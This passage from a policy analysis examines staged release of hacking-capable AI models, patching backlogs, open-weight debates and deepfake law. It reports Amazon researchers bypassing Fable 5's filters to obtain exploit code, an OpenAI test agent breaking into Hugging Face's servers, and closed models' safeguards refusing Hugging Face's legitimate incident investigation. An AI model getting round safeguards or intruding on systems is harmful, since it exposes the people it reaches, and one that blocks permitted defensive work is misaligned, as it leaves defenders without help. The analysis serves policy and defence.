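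The table also covers capabilities that became famous, mostly because they spread, so its medians are probably too short. Anyone using these figures for something unlike the cases in the table should allow for a much longer lag, but also remember that hardly anyone was watching face swapping, which had the shortest lag.

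## What staged release has achieved so far

In the main cases so far, an open equivalent of a withheld model has appeared about five or six months after the announcement. In 2026, that delay gave defenders enough time to find a very large number of software flaws, but they fixed far fewer, at least in the open-source projects where outsiders can count the fixes.

| Model | What the developer withheld | Who had it | For how long | First open equivalent |
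|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Weights | OpenAI and research partners | February to November 2019 | Students' replica, August 2019 |
| Mythos Preview | The whole model | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | From 7 April 2026; a filtered public model followed after 63 days | GLM-5.3 for exploits, about 28 August |
| Mythos 5 | Hacking ability without filters | Vetted defenders | From 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro for network attacks, November |
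| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under a US order | Both models | Nobody, then some US organisations | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | None in that time |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights | Z.ai, which sold access | 14 to about 28 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 itself |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared, among other things, that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI staggered the releases to allow time to study the risks and benefits of each size. The version with 355 million parameters followed in May and the one with 774 million in August. OpenAI released the last, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

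Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. The students, who had never worked on language models before, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that academics had built to study fake news. Their copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most test datasets.

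Others could have done the same, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and Grover's developers also adopted staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI's example therefore influenced other developers, but one group that disagreed was enough to make a comparable model public.

OpenAI used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release for research on misuse and detection. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their cause.

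OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If 1% of a million articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones. Only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. If the detector were 99.9% accurate on both kinds, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system might need, that share would be 91%.

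Critics called the delay needless from the start. According to VentureBeat, some said it hurt scientists who couldn't afford to replicate the model, and others called it a publicity stunt. Gokaslan and colleagues added that defenders need large models to detect the text such models generate. OpenAI had published a collection of its larger models' outputs in May, which weakens that argument because people can train a detector on outputs without having the weights.

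By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Either the delay worked or there was little misuse to prevent, and the later history of text fraud suggests there was little to prevent. GPT-J was a better model than GPT-2, yet the first well-known criminal chatbot based on it appeared two years after its release, so fraudsters probably wouldn't have rushed to use GPT-2. The last two months of the delay are especially hard to defend as protection, because the students' copy was already public. OpenAI said it continued the delay to give other developers a complete test case of staged release.

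OpenAI later staged the releases of DALL·E 2 and Voice Engine too. In both cases, other companies already offered similar tools to the public or soon did.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a much more serious test of staged release, because the withheld model could do real damage and its recipients had a specific job to do. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, many of them running critical infrastructure, CyberScoop reported.

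Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in under seven weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

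The total then grew quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by the project between April and July, plus 5,500 from its scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic bases the count on a survey of some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, an estimate that outsiders cannot check.

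The partners found those flaws by July, well within the 143 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

### How many flaws were fixed

Anthropic has not published a total for fixes by its partners. For open-source software it keeps a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

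| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share doubled, the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, about three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

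That calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. Some reports in the backlog also don't describe real flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports that no human had vetted to maintainers who had agreed to accept unvetted reports.

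Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg found 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings prove genuine, but that figure covers only findings that people have reviewed. As of 8 October, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Curl's rejection rate of more than half is probably not typical either, because curl is unusually well audited and has fewer real flaws left for a model to find.

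The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. It compares Anthropic's total of 37,966 open-source findings with the only 217 fixes recorded in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 of those findings. Between September and November, the total rose by almost 12,000, while the ledger gained 4,613 findings and only 15 fixes.

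The 15 is misleading. Garrity's September analysis for VulnCheck quoted Anthropic's dashboard as listing 421 patched flaws, and by 2 November the dashboard listed 629. Maintainers therefore fixed roughly 200 in that time, but the ledger doesn't show most of those fixes, probably because Anthropic publishes a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. Garrity's own search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. His broader point still holds, since even 629 is small beside nearly 38,000.

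He measured the slower part of the project, though, because open-source fixes often depend on volunteers, while a company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign paid staff to fix it. The security company Brinqa tracked a monthly batch of patches that grew from 167 at the time of the Glasswing announcement to 966 in September. Partners may well have made tens of thousands of fixes, but that is an inference from how busy they seem to be.

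A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the fix reaches the project's own code, but every company that uses the code still has to update. No source gives the number of fixes that those companies have installed. Firefox should be among the best cases, because Mozilla itself fixed the 271 flaws found there and browsers update quickly. GLM-5.3 still broke into six later versions of Firefox in the autumn, partly through a flaw that was still not publicly known after months of searching with Mythos.

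### Did the fixes prevent attacks?

Attackers have exploited only two of Garrity's 442 flaws, as far as he can tell. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the fixes arrived in time, or that attackers had easier options. Brinqa's figures are ambiguous in the same way. The number of patches rose almost sixfold, while the number of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when a patch came out stayed between zero and two a month.

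The rise in attacks in the autumn of 2026 favours the "easier options" explanation, because the attackers used familiar weaknesses, which finding new flaws does not fix. Glasswing prepared defenders for attackers who can cheaply discover and exploit unknown flaws, but the first wave of attacks did not depend on such flaws.

Some sceptics, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, doubt that withholding Mythos Preview mattered at all. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier calls it simply untrue that the model finds flaws better than others do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. He may be right about finding flaws, since there is little public evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at it. But it was far better at building exploits than any model the public could use in April, so withholding it did keep that advantage from criminals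 until August.

### From withheld models to withheld abilities

On 9 June Anthropic switched from withholding the whole model to restricting particular uses of it. It released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Everyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation and sent requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or large-scale copying to the weaker Opus 4.8. Only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had the hacking classifiers turned off. Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

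Staged release gave the public most of the benefit 63 days after Mythos Preview's announcement, while the hacking ability stayed restricted for another 80 days, until GLM-5.3's weights came out. This depended on the filters working. Outside testers searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

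Trusted access grew into a general programme in October. The Hacker News describes three tiers: one for defensive work such as analysing malware, one that also allows authorised attacks on a client's systems, and one with the fewest safeguards, for a few verified organisations. Anthropic tested the system with Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated hacking tasks. The filters blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users in the defensive tier. In the tier for authorised attacks they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

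The protection therefore depends almost entirely on the vetting. Someone who gets into the middle tier with a false identity or a member's stolen credentials can use the model's full hacking ability on these tasks, though Anthropic can still monitor the account and close it.

OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for this work. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security teams, more permissive. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the new version beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. It is hard to say what OpenAI's programme has achieved, because the company hasn't published a count of fixed flaws that can be compared with Anthropic's.

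### The American order of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government made it withdraw them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

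The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so the fullest account of its reasons comes from the company it restricted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

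Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

On 16 June, four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The order could not have prevented the release, but the new model did not give attackers the hacking abilities that the order had suspended. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and the first open model to match Mythos 5 at attacking networks came out in November. Critics could still fairly point out that one of America's best models was unavailable while anyone could download a strong Chinese one. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's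 head of security, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans.

Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look actively for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

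Anthropic also built a new classifier during the interval, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic could probably have built it without withdrawing the model from everyone, since companies routinely fix filters while a service is running. The government mainly gained influence over later releases. In the same month, it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

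The order also hurt the defenders whom Glasswing was meant to help, because they lost access to Mythos 5 as well. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, which limited the damage. The order did more lasting harm to trust outside the United States. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own models.

### Z.ai's two weeks

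Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could use the model through Z.ai's service during that time, although KrASIA reported that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users.

Z.ai's staged release had a fixed end. The company admitted that its restrictions stopped being effective once people could download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, intend their registration rules to last.

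Z.ai did offer defenders some help by inviting open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code. According to Axios, the company also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

Two weeks is too short for much of this to protect users. Maintainers took that long on average to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and the usual disclosure period is 90 days. A partner who found a flaw on the first day might have had a patch ready only by the last, leaving users no time to install it. The hold also did little for the work on safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them in most of their simulated tests. It was probably most useful as a warning, because it gave anyone who read the announcement two weeks' notice that such a model would become public.

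### Defenders outside the group

Staged release also leaves some defenders without early access. Chmura expected Glasswing to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage, but not to stop the capability from spreading. An open-source security researcher told Axios that he studies the best models to see what attackers will soon be able to do, and he worried that restrictions would make this harder for defenders like him.

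The most concrete example is Hugging Face's experience in July, when an OpenAI test agent running an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company tried to use leading American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they flagged questions about the attack as a possible attack. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

In May, Anthropic defended its staged release by arguing that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone safely. It also argued that outsiders benefit from the partners' work, because billions of people rely on the partners' software. It pointed as well to weaker models that anyone can buy, such as Opus 4.7, which business customers had used to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is over three times the number that open-source maintainers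 are known to have patched in seven months. Anthropic offered some customers the tools its partners had used with Mythos Preview, and later widened trusted access.

The argument about shared software is correct but limited. A hospital gets Mozilla's repairs by updating Firefox, even if it has never heard of Glasswing. But it gets no repairs for the old booking system that a local contractor wrote, and a patch doesn't help until the hospital installs it. The chosen group publishes a great many repairs, and each one can make organisations that are slow to install it less safe, because it gives attackers a clue to the flaw.

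The complaint is also weaker if Schneier is right that other models find flaws about as well, because outsiders then lost little by not having Mythos Preview. Exclusion probably mattered little to ordinary code reviewers and more to specialists who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to investigate an attack in progress.

### What a comparison would need

Every judgement here about harm prevented lacks a comparison case. Nobody can observe a 2026 in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The usual substitute is to compare people who received something with similar people who didn't:

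*effect = change in successful attacks on members − change in successful attacks on similar non-members*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful attacks on Glasswing members fell from 20 to 18 while those on comparable organisations rose from 20 to 30. Members would have been expected to suffer 30 attacks as well, so the estimated effect would be 12 fewer. An analyst who looked only at members would see a drop of two and miss most of the benefit. Looking only at members can also make a useless programme look good in a year when attacks fall everywhere.

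Glasswing's first partners are hard to compare with organisations outside the programme, because Anthropic chose partners for their importance and few organisations resemble Microsoft or Apple. The 150 organisations that joined in June are a somewhat better group to study, since others like them were still waiting. Open-source projects would be better still, as there are thousands of them. Anthropic could have scanned a random half first and compared how often attackers exploited flaws in each half.

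The ledger may still provide some evidence. For each flaw that Anthropic hasn't yet made public, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the report on the flaw that reveals nothing about the report's contents. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the report comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Researchers can then check how many of these flaws other people found in the meantime. If the share is high, attackers with ordinary tools could probably have found them too, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public did little to protect those flaws.

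There are early signs that other people are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. In September VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two. Garrity had warned that other people would get to the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited in the queue. However, some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

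## Choosing access controls when the delay is short

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only if somebody uses the time to build defences, and those defences reach people at very different speeds. Two lines of arithmetic help to decide whether a delay is long enough:

*usable head start = diffusion lag − time to enrol defenders*

*margin = usable head start − time the defence needs to reach the people at risk*

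A delay can be enough if everyone is protected before attackers get the capability. Otherwise, the developer needs a longer delay, a faster defence or a control that still works after release. Developers should measure the lag up to the stage at which the relevant attackers can use the capability. A ransomware gang can rent hardware to run a downloaded model, but a fraudster with no technical skill needs a commodity tool.

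### Five months for a browser, a hospital and a bank

Suppose the lag is 150 days, about as long as in the recent hacking cases. All the figures below are assumptions, in days.

| | Browser, patched weekly | Hospital system, patched yearly | Bank that identifies callers by voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion lag | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Enrolling defenders | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Usable head start** | **120** | **120** | **150** |
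| Finding the flaws, or choosing a replacement | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Building and testing | 14 | 30 | 120 |
| Reaching everyone | 21 | 365 | 90 |
| **Total for the defence** | **80** | **440** | **270** |
| **Margin** | **+40** | **−320** | **−120** |

Evidence supports some of these assumptions. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws in their first seven weeks, and maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious one. The American health research agency ARPA-H says careful vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. Hospitals have many connected devices and few IT staff, and they can't easily switch equipment off to test a patch.

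The browser's margin is fairly thin, and would fall to ten days if the lag were four months. The head start also covers only the flaws that defenders find before the open release. After the release, each new repair can show attackers where the flaw was, as it did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

Google has shortened the time its users wait for repairs. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that two versions of Chrome together fixed 1,072 security bugs, and that Google was testing two updates a week. If repairs appear in the public code at random times and an attacker starts on each one immediately, an exploit that takes 48 hours to develop is ready before the update for 71%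 of repairs on a weekly schedule and 43% on a twice-weekly one. If the exploit takes 12 hours, the figures are 93% and 86%, so the faster schedule helps much less. Keeping security repairs out of the public code until the update ships would help more.

The delay still protects some hospitals even though their margin is negative. The patch is ready on day 105 and, if the hospitals' yearly maintenance dates are spread evenly, reaches 12% of them by day 150. Each extra month of delay protects another 8%. Protecting all of them would take a delay of more than 15 months, much longer than in any finished hacking case so far.

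Hospitals could also protect a vulnerable machine faster by cutting it off from the internet or from the rest of the hospital's network, which requires no patch. If that takes 60 days, it fits easily into the head start. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* sets a target of patching in days instead of months. Ordinary office computers may deserve attention before medical devices, though. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported before the recent jump in AI hacking that available data did not show flaws in medical devices to be common routes into hospitals.

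The bank only needs to know that voice cloning works, not to have access to the model, so its enrolment time is zero. Replacing voice identification for every customer takes nine months in this example. The real lag between Microsoft's VALL-E paper and the open release of a convincing voice model was about 21 months, so a bank that began work on the day of the paper would have finished about a year before the release. The lag to the commodity tool was at most a year and perhaps less than a month. A bank that can't replace voice identification in time can still quickly stop approving large payments based on voice alone.

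### Slowing the spread or preparing for it

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models capable of catastrophic misuse away from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees with them that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier. But she objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough soil came under suspicion.

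Toner would use the buffer for large public projects, such as preparing critical infrastructure for AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports short delays and also wants better forecasts, so that preparation can begin before the first demonstration. In the hospital example, a forecast would have to come ten and a half months early to close the gap. She applies her argument only to fixed capabilities. She thinks chip controls can't stop someone from running a few processors in a basement, but they may still limit who can train the most advanced models.

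*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion, and divides it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For cloned voices, that could mean penalties for impersonation, banks no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, and refunds for victims. Refunds are useful however short the delay, because a bank can pay them after the fraud.

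Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more political case against restriction in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect nonproliferation to gain a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit API access, and they fear that each new technology would bring similar demands. They note that the US government once treated encryption software as a controlled export and later had to back down. A defence that depends on a single chokepoint can also fail all at once, for example if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

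Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can give defenders time, and they favour help for schools, hospitals and small businesses that can't defend themselves. But if a hospital needs more than a year to become resilient, a delay of a few months is too short, and they admit that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires. Toner concedes that several new threats arriving together, or a technique that suddenly made already released models better at hacking, could overwhelm any preparations. These are good arguments for starting early, but a delay of a few months is still useful to the people whom a defence can reach in that time.

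### More choices than open or closed

In 2022 Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and prevents them from copying or altering it. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, a hosted demonstration, an API, downloadable weights and full openness. More open releases let more outsiders study a model but leave the developer with less control.

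Nobody can undo an open release, so it makes sense to start with the more closed option while a model's capabilities are still unknown. Starting closed loses this advantage if someone else has already openly released an equivalent model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues build their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* around that comparison. They ask for a model's marginal risk:

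*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm with the tools people already have*

Their method also involves checking which defences exist and how easily people could improve them. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't made the comparison properly. By this test, releasing OpenAI's Voice Engine to the public in 2024 would have added little to the risk of voice fraud, while GLM-5.3 added more to the risk of hacking.

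The test can miss a large cumulative increase in expected harm when releases come quickly. If ten models in a row each raise expected harm by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but expected harm has risen to 2.6 times its starting level. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do at the start of the year.

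### The argument over open weights

Open models help some defenders immediately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of an intruder's recorded actions after the safeguards on closed models blocked the work. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the company did not have to send the stolen credentials outside its own computers. The attacker had spread through several internal systems over a weekend, so a week-long application for trusted access would have been too late.

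According to the disclosure, this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and its advice to defenders is to have a capable model ready before an attack. They can do that with an open model or by getting advance approval to use a closed one, though using a closed model may still mean sending sensitive evidence to another company.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks.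 Delangue's claim is strongest for organisations that can deploy a new defence immediately, and it offers little to those that can't install the fixes they already have.

On 24 July 2026 Hugging Face joined Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, CrowdStrike and others in signing Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that restricting Mythos Preview controlled one model, not the capability. That may be true of finding flaws but not of building exploits.

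Dario Amodei replied to the letter in a statement for Anthropic. He opposes a ban on open weights, partly because it would bind legitimate American businesses and leave criminals free to use the models. He wants safety tests to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but not for smaller ones. He doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he worries that models may help people make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case. A five-month head start barely matters when the defence takes that long.

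Both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Amodei's proposal to decide by testing is sensible, but it needs a rule for what happens when a model fails. Without one, defenders would only learn what is coming, which is useful mainly if they have time to act.

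### When each control stops working

| Control | When it stops working | What can remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and vetting on a closed model | When an equivalent open model appears, or someone steals the weights | Records of misuse on that service |
| Delayed weights | On the release date | Repairs made in the meantime |
| Filtered training data | When someone supplies the missing knowledge | The cost of supplying it |
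| Rules for hosting companies | When the model runs on hardware the user controls | Less access for people without hardware |
| Rules for model-sharing sites and app stores | When copies move elsewhere | Fewer casual users |
| Criminal law | No fixed date | Deterrence, if police can identify offenders |
| Takedown duties | No fixed date, but not on sites that ignore them | Less spread of each image |

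Restrictions on a closed model lose most of their value against skilled attackers once an equivalent is free. They can still deter people who won't look for another tool, as X's restrictions on Grok did.

Filtering the training data is the only control in the table that stays with the weights when someone copies them. AISI notes that refusals trained into a model are often easy to reverse, but removing dangerous knowledge before training may give longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with almost seven billion parameters. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Training a model of that size on that much text would take roughly nine hours on one modern data-centre chip, so assembling the text is probably the greater obstacle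 for an attacker. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt.

Filtering training data seems poorly suited to hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still had strong results after Moonshot removed its hacking data. Filtering is more promising where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and has few innocent uses.

While the best open models are too large for a home computer, hosting companies can verify customers, keep records and screen requests with a separate program, such as Mistral's open-weight classifier Shieldstral. This would add a partial barrier between open release and the consumer-grade stage, and that period could last a year or more for the strongest hacking models. A gang can avoid the barrier by using its own chips or by renting bare hardware from a company that never looks at what runs on it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the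 Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after developers have lost control of the weights.

When model-sharing sites and app stores remove a nudify app or a model of a real person, existing copies remain, but the tool becomes harder to find. Most customers find such tools through a search, an advertisement or a link, so removal works best against commodity tools, whose customers have the least skill. Toner and the Knight essay both recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and dangerous materials. This screening doesn't depend on which AI model the buyer used, or whether they used one at all.

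### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Criminal law can apply to the act no matter which model was used, so it is especially useful for face swapping and fake nudes, where the software has been free for years.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Victims have to find an image before they can request its removal, and the requirement doesn't apply to fakes that people keep private. A generator can also produce many images within 48 hours. At its estimated rate in early January 2026, Grok would have added about 400,000 sexualised images of women to X in that time. Restricting the generator was the only practical way to stop that many images.

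British law also applies earlier, when the image is made. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the government announced a ban on nudify tools. Such a ban can force sellers out of app stores and cut them off from payment companies, but people who already have the software at home are affected mainly by the law on creating images.

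A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes. In the spring of 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed adding nudify tools to the AI Act's banned practices. According to CEPA, an American think tank, the Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and text. These marks help honest companies identify their output, but they do little against a person who runs an open model and switches the marking off. Labelling a sexual image as AI-generated also doesn't undo the harm it causes.

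### How governments treat open weights

The United States has a voluntary review process for closed frontier models that excludes open ones. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give government evaluators up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The government kept the resulting framework private, but people briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

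Fortune (2026) noted that this seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including them might have changed little. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry in August they were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models.

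A government review also takes time without enrolling any outside defenders. If the model is still secret, rivals have less to copy, so the delay may do little harm. If the developer has already announced the model, 30 days of review would reduce a 120-day head start to 90. CEPA argues that reviews in general can keep the best models from the people who secure software.

The American measures that followed don't control open release either. The safety accord that six large AI companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. In November the administration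 was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described the plan as a way to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions. Disclosure might reduce Chinese developers' income, but criminals wouldn't comply with the requirement.

A mandatory American licence would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

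The EU imposes the clearest duties on developers of open models. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. A model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.3, would exceed the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens, an amount within reach for recent open models. The threshold measures computing rather than hacking ability, so a small model distilled from a dangerous one could fall below it, but the Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk.

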